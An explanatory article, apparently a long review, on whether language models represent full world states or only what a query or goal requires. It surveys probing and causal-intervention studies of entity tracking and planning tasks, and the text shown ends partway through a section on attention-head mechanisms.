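# Do language models compute only what a goal requires? Evidence and consequences for facts no one asks about

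## What it means for a language model to track a situation

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running a language model repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Much of the text people give these systems describes a changing situation, such as a script deleting some files and renaming others, or a patient stopping one drug and starting another. Answering questions about text like this requires entity tracking, which means keeping account of the properties and locations of things as they change.

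A program could track a situation in at least two ways. It could keep a complete record and update it after every sentence, or it could wait for a question and then work out only the quantity the question names. Without errors, both methods give the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which method a model uses. The methods differ in what the program has already worked out when a question doesn't mention the fact that matters. To see that difference, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model.

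### Inside a transformer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends that vector through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector at each token position as the layers update it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, which stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold much more than the identity of one word.

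Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another, so a word near the start of a prompt can affect an answer at the end only through attention. Each layer contains many small components called attention heads. A head scores the positions in the text, collects information from the residual streams with high scores, and writes the result into the stream at its own position.

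A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes for each text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token over an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses. It can change what a model states more than what it works out. For example, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found that instruction tuning made one family of open models far better at naming an object's final location, but no better at ranking the right location above a wrong one. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token of that reasoning joins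 the text and gets its own position and residual stream.

Binding is a model's internal link between an entity and its attribute. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of a text where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model can represent both people and both countries and still fail to answer where Bob lives if it doesn't represent which person goes with which country. This pairing exists only in the text, so the model must hold it in its activations rather than its parameters.

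Researchers look for such links with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a model's activations, and a fact is decodable if a probe can predict it, whether or not the model uses it. A causal intervention changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Feng and Steinhardt ran a model on a text about two people and two countries, then replaced the activations at the first country's name with the matching activations from a run on a text with other names and countries. When asked about the first person, the model now favoured the substituted country's capital, while its answer about the second person stayed the same. This is good evidence that the activations at the country's name held the information the answer depended on. Such work needs access to a model's internals, so most published examples, including this one, use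 small or open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) rather than the frontier models of late 2026.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built a test that much of the later research has adopted. Each scenario begins by describing seven boxes, each holding up to three objects from a list of 100 ordinary nouns. Twelve operations follow. PUT adds objects to a box, REMOVE takes them out, and MOVE transfers them between boxes. Each test item ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, which the model must complete with exactly the right objects. Kim and Schuster wrote a separate item for every box at the start and after every operation, which makes 91 items per scenario. Because the items cover every box equally, the text before the last sentence doesn't indicate which box that sentence will name.

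The example below comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). Tang, Zhao and colleagues shortened the list of operations to three. The example ends with "Box 1 contains the".

| Box | Opening description | PUT watch into 1 | REMOVE jar from 2 | MOVE apple from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | apple | apple | (empty) |
| 1 | peach | peach, watch | peach, watch | peach, watch, apple |
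| 2 | clock, jar | clock, jar | clock | clock |
| 3 | television | television | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin | pin | pin |

The last column gives the world state, which is the full set of facts about the situation at the end of the story. The world state also includes the fact that the jar is now in no box. The unfinished sentence is the query, which specifies the quantity the model should produce. Everything in the last column outside the row for Box 1 is unqueried state.

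The query requires only a small part of the world state. The text mentions nine objects, each in one of seven boxes or in none, which allows $8^9$, or about 134 million, world states if we ignore the limit on box size. The answer depends only on whether each object is in Box 1, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible answers. The correct answer here (peach, watch, apple) is the same in $7^6 = 117{,}649$ different worlds, and a model can give it without distinguishing between any of them.

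Answering a query about one box can, however, require knowing what another box contained. The table's last step doesn't require this, because the text mentions the apple and a model can add it to Box 1 without working out what was in Box 0. Kim and Schuster also wrote a harder version with an operation that moves all the contents of one box into another without listing them. If the text had used that operation to move Box 0's contents into Box 1, a model would need to work out what Box 0 contained at the time to determine what Box 1 contains. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that when no operation touches the box in question, copying from the opening description is enough.

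Drożdż and Heilbron object that the box format is closer to a puzzle, or to running a program, than to reading. They used short stories instead, and two open models of about 70 billion parameters answered almost perfectly. The objection is fair if the task is meant to measure how well models understand ordinary prose, and the box task would be a poor guide to what the frontier models of late 2026 can do. But the artificial format is useful for studying a model's internals, because every fact about every box has a definite value at every point in the text, and researchers can compare the activations with that value.

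### What the causal mask rules out

Transformers that generate text have a causal mask, a restriction on attention: a head can collect information from its own position and earlier ones, never from later ones. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write the restriction as

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_{1:t})$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including that position, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The vector depends on the text so far and on nothing else. Applied to the boxes, this has the following effect.

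1. The model processes the opening description. Its activations at "peach" can reflect the words up to "peach" but not the watch or the apple that will join it.
2. The operations follow. At the end of the sentence that takes the jar out of Box 2, attention can reach both that sentence and the opening description, so the model could work out here that only the clock is left. The mask does not prevent it. Equally, nothing in the text so far indicates whether anyone will ask about Box 2.
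3. The query arrives and adds new positions. Attention at these positions can draw on everything earlier, but it cannot change anything there.
4. Now suppose the query had named Box 5. Every activation before the box number in the query would have been exactly the same, and the two runs would differ only from that number onwards.

When the query comes last, therefore, the activations over the story cannot be selective in favour of that query. Tang and colleagues likewise note that, in their own experiments, the model cannot specifically track the queried box during the description and the operations. Yet they also write that current models tend to compute only "goal-relevant variables". At the story's positions, "goal" can only mean what training made likely to be useful, because the computation can depend on what a particular user wants only from the query onwards. A model trained exclusively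 on prompts that end with a question about Box 1 might well learn to follow Box 1 and ignore the rest. Its activations would then look as if the model had anticipated the question, but they would reflect a habit from training, and the model would follow the same habit on a prompt that ended with a question about Box 5.

The mask applies within a sentence as well. In *Tim loves tea*, an example from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), the activations at "Tim" can contain nothing about tea, because tea comes later. A model therefore cannot work out who loves tea by searching for the name that has "tea" stored alongside it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it first has to retrieve a pointer to Tim and then follow it. Tang and colleagues reworded the box task partly for a similar reason. The opening description in Kim and Schuster's original names the box before its contents.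 The new wording puts the object before the box number in every phrase, so the model has already processed the object when it reaches the number.

Putting the query first lets the activations over the story depend on it, but the model then processes the query without the story. Ok and Lee's results suggest that this lowers accuracy. They gave 21 open models of up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came first and 54.5% when the question and answer options came first. Ok and Lee attribute the drop to the model encoding the options without access to the passage. When they kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5%, which supports their explanation. The models also did worse with the question first when they wrote free answers, so the effect isn't limited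 to multiple choice.

Companies generally do not publish the architecture of their frontier models, but there are signs that the restriction matters in commercial systems too. Ok and Lee tested a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode off and found a gap of almost 12 points in the same direction.

### Learned, computed and used

The question of whether a model "tracks" Box 2 combines at least three questions. The first is whether training on next-token prediction produced a general ability to update the contents of a container. Researchers can study this by comparing models with different training histories, as Kim and Schuster did when they traced success on the box task to code in the training data. The second is whether the model, when it processes the sentence about the jar, computes that Box 2 now holds only the clock, and if so, at which positions. Researchers study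 this mainly with probes. The third is whether this result, if there is one, affects the answer, which only causal interventions test directly.

Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. A model may have learned to update containers but not do so on this text, perhaps because nothing in it resembles the texts where updating helped. It may compute that the clock is alone in Box 2 and then never use the result, as one would expect if the query is about Box 1. If a researcher finds no information about the clock at the last token, where the model is about to list the contents of Box 1, that information may still be present at the positions where the text mentions Box 2. Claims that a model does or does not "have" a world state are therefore hard to assess without knowing which question they address and where in the text the researcher looked.

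### Uncomputed and unrecoverable facts

Suppose a model finishes the story without having worked out, at any position, that Box 2 contains only the clock. The fact is uncomputed but not lost, because the sentences that settle it are still in the context, the text available to the model. A query about Box 2 creates new positions, and attention at those positions reaches back to the clock, the jar and the removal, so the model can work out the contents then. Kim and Schuster rely on this when they defend their task against the objection that no human could remember seven boxes. They argue that a transformer can look back at any token, so the fair comparison is with a person who may reread the page.

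Some networks compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size and keep no access to the original text. Such a network must select what to store before it receives a question or task, and it cannot recover what it leaves out. A transformer loses information in a similar way only when the relevant text falls outside its context window, the maximum length of text it can handle at once. Kim and Schuster caution that their results do not extend to texts longer than that.

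Repeating a prompt gives an idea of how much information a model can recover from a text but does not have readily available. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven commercial models from early 2025 a list of fifty names and then asked for the twenty-fifth. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time. It answered correctly 97% of the time when the whole prompt was repeated, so that it processed the second copy of the list after the question. The name was in the text and the model's parameters were the same in both cases. Padding other prompts with full stops to the same length brought no improvement, so extra length does not seem to be the cause. Seeing the question early may not explain the whole gain, however, because the model could also draw on the complete first copy of the list while processing the second.

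Chain of thought helps for a related reason, because the tokens a model writes come after the entire prompt and can depend on all of it. For Gemini 3 Flash, Ok and Lee found that written reasoning cut the penalty for the unfavourable order from nearly 12 points to 2. Leviathan and colleagues saw little further benefit from repeating the prompt once they let models reason step by step, because the reasoning often began by restating it.

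All of these recoveries depend on something that prompts the computation. A user who asks about Box 2 will probably learn about the clock. If the user asks only about Box 1, they get a correct answer, but knowing about the clock might matter a great deal to them, and whether the model mentions it may depend on what it worked out without being asked.

Researchers disagree about how much of a situation language models represent. Some hold that models keep only what the goal requires, so the activations encode information about the clock only if training made it useful. Others hold that models assemble state when asked, so the relevant facts stay scattered through the text until the model combines them to answer a query about Box 2. A third view is that models represent more than is asked, so the activations may encode the clock's location even when the query concerns only Box 1.

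## The case that models keep only what the goal requires

The claim that language models keep only what a goal requires goes back to Li, Cao and Cheung (2024). *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some had trained probes that recovered a described situation from a model's activations, while others had reported failures on similar but harder texts. Li and colleagues argued that many tasks don't need the full world state. A model may then do well with a simplified record, which a probe for the full state would miss.

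The paper's opening example is a text that places objects, including a key, in boxes. Someone who only has to say how many objects each box holds can keep a count per box and forget which objects they are. Those counts don't show where the key is or what the boxes will contain after someone moves it. A researcher who probed for the key's location would find nothing, and might conclude that the boxes weren't represented at all.

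### What an abstraction may discard

Li and colleagues borrowed from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, to define what a simplified record leaves out. A reinforcement learning problem has states $s$, actions $a$, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that simplifies the problem by mapping each state to an abstract state that several states can share. The paper uses three kinds, which differ in what two states must have in common before $\phi$ can merge them.

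A dynamics-preserving abstraction (the paper's term is "world-irrelevant") merges $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. For every action $a$ and abstract state $x$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in\phi^{-1}(x)}T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in\phi^{-1}(x)}T(s'\mid s_2,a),$$

where the sums run over all the states that $\phi$ maps to $x$. An agent with this record can still predict which abstract state each action will lead to.

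A $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction has a weaker condition. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The abstraction can merge two states if these values agree:

$$Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every } a.$$

A $\pi^*$-irrelevant abstraction only requires that the best action is the same:

$$\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2).$$

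The $Q^*$- and $\pi^*$-irrelevant abstractions are both goal-oriented, because they keep what an agent needs to evaluate or choose actions for one goal and may lose everything else.

Suppose a traveller wants to get home as quickly as possible and can take a bus or a train. Each minute of travel reduces the reward by one unit.

| Day | Bus | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | red, direct, 30 minutes | direct, 40 minutes |
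| Tuesday | blue, direct, 30 minutes | direct, 40 minutes |
| Wednesday | blue, 10 minutes to the market, then another bus for 20 minutes | direct, 40 minutes |
| Thursday | blue, direct, 30 minutes | direct, 60 minutes |

A dynamics-preserving abstraction can merge Monday and Tuesday, because the colour of the bus has no effect on the journey. It must keep Wednesday separate, because that day's bus goes to the market first. A $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction can merge Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, because the journey takes 30 minutes by bus and 40 by train on each of those days. It keeps Thursday separate, because the train takes 60 minutes that day. A $\pi^*$-irrelevant abstraction can merge all four days, because the bus is always faster.

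This does no harm while the goal stays the same. But if the bus breaks down, a traveller who remembers only that the bus is best doesn't know how long the train will take. A traveller who remembers both journey times does, but still doesn't know whether the bus stops at the market, which matters if they need to buy milk.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Thomas Walsh, Lihong Li and Michael Littman, describes another weakness of the coarsest record. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are problems of the kind defined above.) An agent that plans with a record preserving the dynamics or the optimal values finds a plan that is also optimal in the original problem. If the record preserves only the best action, the plan can be worse. In the paper's small grid world, the $\pi^*$ version kept the horizontal position but dropped the vertical position and a colour variable, and standard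 planning methods then produced a suboptimal policy. A record of the best action is enough for an agent that has already worked out what to do, but it may not be enough to work that out. It therefore matters which of the two goal-oriented abstractions a language model keeps.

### A task that separates the abstractions

Probes can distinguish these abstractions only in a task where they differ. Li and colleagues note that they nearly coincide in the board game Othello, because the legal moves reveal most of the board. So they designed REPLACE, a task in which a model plans how to rearrange objects. One of their examples has five containers in a row, listed here from left to right.

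| Container | Current situation | Desired situation |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket A | car, key | car |
| Basket A (the agent is here) | creature, letter | creature |
| Basket B | beer | (empty) |
| Crate A | coat | coat, beer |
| Basket C | crown | crown |

The agent can move one step left or right, grab an object from the container beside it, or put one it holds into that container. It must end up holding anything the desired situation doesn't mention, which here means the key and the letter. The prompt gives the initial and desired situations and the operations so far (the agent started at Basket B and moved left once), and the model must list the remaining operations. One shortest plan is to grab the letter, move left, grab the key, move right twice, grab the beer, move right again and put the beer down.

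Li and colleagues described each state with predicates, which are statements such as "the crown is in the fifth container". They worked out which predicates each abstraction needs.

| Predicate | Value in the example | Abstractions that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers, in order | Bucket A, Basket A, Basket B, Crate A, Basket C | none (full state only) |
| Current contents of every container | as in the table above | dynamics-preserving |
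| Desired contents of every container | as in the table above | dynamics-preserving |
| Objects to hold at the end | key, letter | dynamics-preserving |
| Agent's location | second container | dynamics-preserving, $Q^*$ |
| Objects the agent holds now | none | dynamics-preserving, $Q^*$ |
| Contents of the container beside the agent | creature, letter | $Q^*$ |
| Containers still to visit | here, one left, one right, two right | $Q^*$ |
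| Next object to handle | letter | $Q^*$, $\pi^*$ |
| Where that object is | in the container beside the agent | $\pi^*$ |

The last two rows determine the next action. The agent should grab the next object if it is in the container beside the agent, put it down if the agent already holds it, and move toward it if it is to the left or right. (Grabbing the letter on the way back from Bucket A would take as many operations, but the paper labels the letter as the next object.) The $Q^*$ version adds the route, which determines how many operations remain, and the facts that determine which actions are legal. Neither goal-oriented abstraction includes the crown's location, because the crown is already in the right place and a planner can ignore it.

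### What the probes found

One dataset, GRIPPER, uses a row of containers, as in the example. The other, COOK, uses food ingredients in a two-by-three grid of rooms. Each has 50,000 instances for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some GRIPPER prompts leave out part of the current or desired situation, so the model has to infer it. Li and colleagues tested open-weight models with 70 million to 17 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi3 and Pythia families, and a small transformer they trained from scratch. They either put two worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the models on correct plans. They fine-tuned on only 10,000 of the training instances to avoid changing the models' representations too much.

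With worked examples alone, most of the models could hardly do the task. Llama2-13b reached the desired situation in 3.07% of GRIPPER cases and Mistral in 2.12%. Phi3-17b did best, at 18.78%. Fine-tuning raised Llama2-13b's success rate to 88.30% and Mistral's to 92.15%, and the gains on COOK were almost as large.

The researchers then trained probes, each a neural network with two layers, on the activations at the last position in the text, where the model predicts its next action. They took the activations from the sixth layer from the end, which worked best of the three layers they tried. Some predicates are easier to guess than others, so they converted each probe's score $x$ into a recovery rate,

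$$\frac{\max(x-\beta,\,0)}{1-\beta}\times 100\%,$$

where $\beta$ is the score of random guesses that follow the frequencies of the possible answers. If guessing scores 0.2 and the probe scores 0.6, for example, the recovery rate is 50%. The table gives rounded rates on GRIPPER, where "prompted" means two worked examples and no fine-tuning.

| Predicate | Llama2-13b, prompted | Llama2-13b, fine-tuned | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, fine-tuned | Phi3-17b, prompted |
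|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | 21 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 40 |
| Current contents of every container | 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Desired contents of every container | 11 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Objects to hold at the end | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent's location | 17 | 98 | 59 | 99 | 76 |
| Objects the agent holds now | 32 | 29 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| Contents beside the agent | 44 | 91 | 54 | 95 | 43 |
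| Containers still to visit | 0 | 59 | 10 | 59 | 8 |
| Next object to handle | 12 | 80 | 32 | 83 | 37 |
| Where that object is | 18 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 60 |

Fine-tuning greatly increased the rates for the next object, its direction and the route, but barely changed the rates for the contents of all the containers. The averages for each abstraction follow the same pattern. In Llama3-8b, fine-tuning raised the average rate from about 27% to 87.8% for the $\pi^*$ predicates, from about 27% to 73.0% for the $Q^*$ predicates, and from about 15% to 30.6% for the dynamics-preserving predicates. The 30.6% falls to about 14% without the agent's location, which the $Q^*$ abstraction also includes.

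Li and colleagues conclude that models that do the task reasonably well keep enough information to estimate the long-term effect of their actions, which is more than the next step requires. The recovery rates for the route partly support this, though they stay below 60% in these models. The predicate for which objects the agent holds is an exception to the overall pattern. It determines which objects the agent may put down, so it matters for the goal, and the paper lists it among the successes. But its recovery rate is close to 30% in every model, including the tiny Pythia, and fine-tuning doesn't change it.

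### Making an irrelevant fact relevant

The best evidence for the view comes from an experiment with coloured objects. Some GRIPPER prompts mention colours, but these don't affect the plan. Li and colleagues wrote a variant in which the agent can also paint objects, as long as the new colour differs from the old one. To do this, the agent needs to know which colours a nearby object does not have. The recovery rate for that fact was zero in a Llama2-13b fine-tuned on the original task and 37.7% in one fine-tuned on the variant. The rate for the plain colour predicate was below 2% in both models.

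The same sort of information became decodable when the task began to require it, and only in the form that the task required. This is hard to explain if models record everything, or if some kinds of fact are harder to decode than others. However, the comparison is between two models with different fine-tuning. It shows that training for a goal affects what a model represents at the position where it acts, but not that a single model changes what it represents when a user states a different goal, which is closer to how people use chat assistants.

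### Facts at other positions

The low rates for the contents of the containers all come from probing the last position. Li and colleagues also probed the activations where the text mentions each object. In the fine-tuned Llama2-13b, this raised the recovery rate for the current contents of the containers to 95.7%, from 8% in the main experiment. Adding the activations from the last position lowered it slightly, to 93.3%. But for the contents beside the agent, the mentions alone gave 42.5%, and adding the last position raised this to 92.1%.

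They interpret this to mean that the model combines the objects' locations with the agent's location to work out what is nearby, then discards the locations. That is a reasonable account of the last position, but the model as a whole has not lost the information, since the crown's location can still be decoded at the word "crown". The model may be doing very little tracking, however. In the example prompts, each container is named just before its contents, and the containers appear in order from left to right, so a probe could recover most locations from traces of the surrounding words.

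The main comparison is also uneven. To test for a particular object, the researchers had to give the probe a vector representing it. For the contents beside the agent, they used the activations at the object's mentions, which carry information about its location. For the contents of every container, they used only the model's fixed vector for the word. This difference probably explains why the contents beside the agent reach about 44% even in models that can hardly do the task, since the mentions alone gave nearly as much in the fine-tuned Llama2-13b. It also means that the contrast between 91% and 8% makes the model look more selective than it is.

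### A stated goal and training on plans

Every REPLACE prompt describes the desired situation and ends with a request for the operations that achieve it. At the last position, the model can use the whole goal and its next output should be an action, so it isn't surprising that information about that action dominates there. The initial situation comes before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the goal from affecting what the model computes there. The experiment therefore shows what a model gathers once it has a goal, but it doesn't test a goal that omits a fact the user would want to know.

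The strongest results also come from models fine-tuned on plans, which trains them to produce the next action but provides no direct training signal for carrying the crown's location to the last position. Phi3-17b is the most useful case for testing whether ordinary training has the same effect, because it was the only model that did much of the task without fine-tuning. Its averages without fine-tuning are much closer together, at about 26% for the dynamics-preserving predicates, 38% for $Q^*$ and 48% for $\pi^*$. The probes recovered the names of the containers, which no plan requires, slightly better than the next object to handle (40% against 37%).

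Part of the score for the names may come from how the dataset assigns them. In the paper's examples, Basket C always stands to the right of Baskets A and B, so the letter alone gives some information about the position, and even the 70-million-parameter Pythia scores 18%. That wouldn't explain why the score rises to 31% in Phi3-3.8b and 40% in Phi3-17b. The increase between the two Phi3 models also contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that the larger one improves only on goal-oriented predicates. After fine-tuning on plans, Phi3-17b's score for the names fell to 23%, so this model's narrowing toward what the goal requires seems to come more from the fine-tuning than from the original training.

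### Training on moves that don't serve the goal

Li and colleagues tested whether training on less purposeful behaviour, rather than only good plans, would broaden the model's record. They fine-tuned Llama3-8b on action sequences that included random legal moves. The average for the dynamics-preserving predicates fell from 30.6% to 27.4%. The goal-oriented averages fell further, from 73.0% to 63.3% for $Q^*$ and from 87.8% to 72.1% for $\pi^*$, but remained far higher. At least at the last position, adding random moves made less information about the plan available from the model, and no more about the world.

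In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) judged random moves more favourably. They fine-tuned Gemma2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, on plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by plane. Some copies learned from near-optimal plans and others from random walks, in which every step is legal and the final state counts as the goal. They then stopped each model partway through a plan and compared the probabilities it gave to every possible next action. The models trained on random walks gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one in about 81% of test plans, compared with about 9% for those trained on near-optimal plans.

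The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Li and colleagues probed activations, while the 81% and 9% figures come from output probabilities. When Emami and colleagues probed activations, they could tell legal from illegal actions almost perfectly, regardless of which plans the model was trained on. The models trained on near-optimal plans had the information but didn't express it in their outputs. One would also expect a model that has seen only good plans to give legal but pointless moves a low probability, so a low probability is weak evidence that the model can't tell a move is legal.

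Relevance to the goal does not fully explain the results of their other probes. In the block-stacking task, the probes predicted perfectly whether the robot arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on top of which, even though the goal consists of such relations. Emami and colleagues suggest that the relation may be harder for a probe to learn because any particular block is rarely on top of any other, whereas the arm is empty about half the time. A low probe score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information. The recovery rate used for REPLACE corrects for lucky guesses but not for this difficulty.

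### A model without fine-tuning on the task

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary use. It used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, without fine-tuning it for the task. The model was given a complete text map of a small maze and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. From its activations, the researchers decoded a coarse map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The activations contained broader spatial information and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, but mainly information about the next step afterwards.

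This agrees with the REPLACE results about the moment of action, and here the narrowing appears without any training on mazes. But the broader information was present earlier in the same run, so a researcher who probed only after the reasoning would have underestimated what the model had represented.

Objects that are useless for the goal can also influence the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in mazes with no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. A system that computed only what its goal required would have ignored the key. One likely explanation is that keys usually matter in the games and stories that models learn from, so what a model treats as relevant depends partly on its training and partly on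 the goal in the prompt.

### From "tendency" to "only"

Li and colleagues' main claim, as their abstract puts it, is that fine-tuning and advanced pre-training strengthen a "tendency of maintaining goal-oriented abstractions during decoding", which prioritizes completing the task over recovering the state of the world. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that more general abstractions are mostly absent from the models' representations, but they caution that their findings are specific to the models and the task they studied.

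Tang and colleagues base their remark about "goal-relevant variables" on this paper. They keep the hedge "tend to", but write that models "only compute" these variables, whereas the paper's claim is that models prioritize "maintaining" them during decoding. A fact that is missing from the last position may still be present elsewhere, as the probes at the objects' mentions showed. Tang and colleagues also apply the result to "current models", although it is strongest in models fine-tuned on plans, the largest of which had 17 billion parameters. There are no comparable published measurements for the frontier models of late 2026.

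The data support the weaker wording. At the position where a model fine-tuned to plan chooses an action, much more can be decoded about its next steps than about the full arrangement of objects. Models without this fine-tuning show the same tendency, but much more weakly. Tang and colleagues use the stronger wording to suggest why models may not fully track a world state when the query is unspecified. REPLACE can't test that suggestion, because all of its prompts state the goal.

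## The case that models work out a situation only when asked

A model's answers rarely show whether it kept track of a situation while reading or worked it out once the question arrived. In one short story that Drożdż and Heilbron wrote to compare models with people, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and the question is where the key is. A reader who hasn't kept track of locations can still answer by finding the last sentence that mentions the key and reading where the key went. This shortcut gives the right answer in every example story in their paper.

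High scores on such stories are therefore compatible with both methods. One of Drożdż and Heilbron's tests compared the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and 410 million parameters were enough to match people, who averaged 79.3%. People's accuracy fell as the stories gained objects and moves, but that of the two largest models did not. This pattern could arise if the large models keep an excellent record of everything, or if they look up only the object in the question, since the other objects would then make little difference. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that outputs alone can't identify the algorithm.

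### Four hypotheses

Tang and colleagues looked inside models as they completed stories from the box task, which end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They tested two pairs of competing hypotheses. The first pair, H1 and H2, is about what the model has worked out by the end of the text, and the second, H3 and H4, is about how it works out the queried box's contents across the layers at the last position.

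| Hypothesis | What the model does | What probes should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Builds up the world state as it reads | The last position encodes the contents of every box |
| H2 | Gathers facts about the queried box once the query names it | The last position encodes the contents of the queried box but not the others |
| H3 | Applies the relevant operations one after another, layer by layer | Earlier contents of the queried box are most decodable in earlier layers |
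| H4 | Combines the relevant operations in parallel | Earlier contents are decodable in about the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately |

Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, then gains a watch and finally an apple. Under H3, probes would detect "peach" first, "peach, watch" a few layers later and the full list later still. Under H4, the full list would appear without these stages. Probes for the earlier contents would still partly succeed, because the earlier lists overlap with the final one.

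### Probes at the last position

Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the", with a separate probe for each layer and each of the 100 possible objects. They used three kinds:

- **Global probes** predict which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does. Guessing among these eight outcomes gives about 12% accuracy.
- **Local probes** predict whether the object is in the queried box, so guessing gives about 50%.
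- **Mention probes** predict whether the text mentions the object at all.

The main results count only the objects that the text mentions, because most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given story and a probe could score well by always predicting absence. In CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model with extra training on code, global accuracy stayed below 30% in every layer, while local accuracy came close to 90%. The mention probes also did well, so the last position carried information about objects in other boxes, but not about which box each object was in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models follow H2.

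The local probes' accuracy overstates how well they recover a box's contents, because most pairs of a box and an object are false. In the example story from the first section, six boxes still hold something at the end and the text mentions nine objects, which makes 54 pairs. Only eight of them are true, so probes that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. The paper's appendix gives two more informative measures. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were really in it (precision). So the last position does encode the queried box's contents, but these probes recover them only roughly.

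The evidence on layers favours H4. Tang and colleagues trained further probes for the earlier contents of the queried box and tested them on stories that the model had completed correctly. In both models, the probe results for earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers, whether one operation or several had affected the box.

The models did the task badly in the format used to compare global and local probes, which weakens the comparison. That format was the bare story, without instructions or examples. Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly the right contents in 26% to 56% of cases, depending on how many operations affected the queried box. With instructions and two worked examples, it did so in 57% to 91%. A model that often fails to track the boxes may lack a world state for that reason, and the comparison didn't include the prompt on which the model did best.

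### The search for a running record

A model could also keep a running record at the operations. At the end of "Put the watch into Box 1", it could store that Box 1 now holds the peach and the watch. To answer a later query about Box 1, it would only need to fetch the record from the last operation on that box.

Tang and colleagues probed for such records at the box number, which comes last in each operation. The table compares the results with those from probes at the final "the".

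| Model and position | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, operations | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, operations | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The probes' accuracy is nearly the same at the operations as at the final "the", but their precision is far lower at the operations, where most of the objects they placed in a box weren't in it. Tang and colleagues infer that the model assembles the contents only after the query phrase.

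However, this search covered only the last layer, chosen because the local probes at the final "the" had worked best in the last few layers. Information at an earlier position may be strongest in much lower layers, as it was for their own probes for removed objects, which worked best around layers 5 to 10. They could therefore have missed a running record in the middle layers of an operation phrase. A test with the removal probes does support their conclusion, since accuracy was close to chance when they checked whether a later phrase still carried the removals from earlier ones. The record could also be spread over many positions, so that no single vector contains all of it.

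### Finding an object by its position

If the model hasn't worked out the contents of Box 1 before the query arrives, it has to find them in the text. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B does this in stories where nothing moves. They replaced what one attention head passes to another with activations from an unrelated story, and recorded which replacements most reduced the probability of the right object. This way they identified 72 heads in four groups. When they replaced each remaining head's output with its average, the model's accuracy stayed at 66%.

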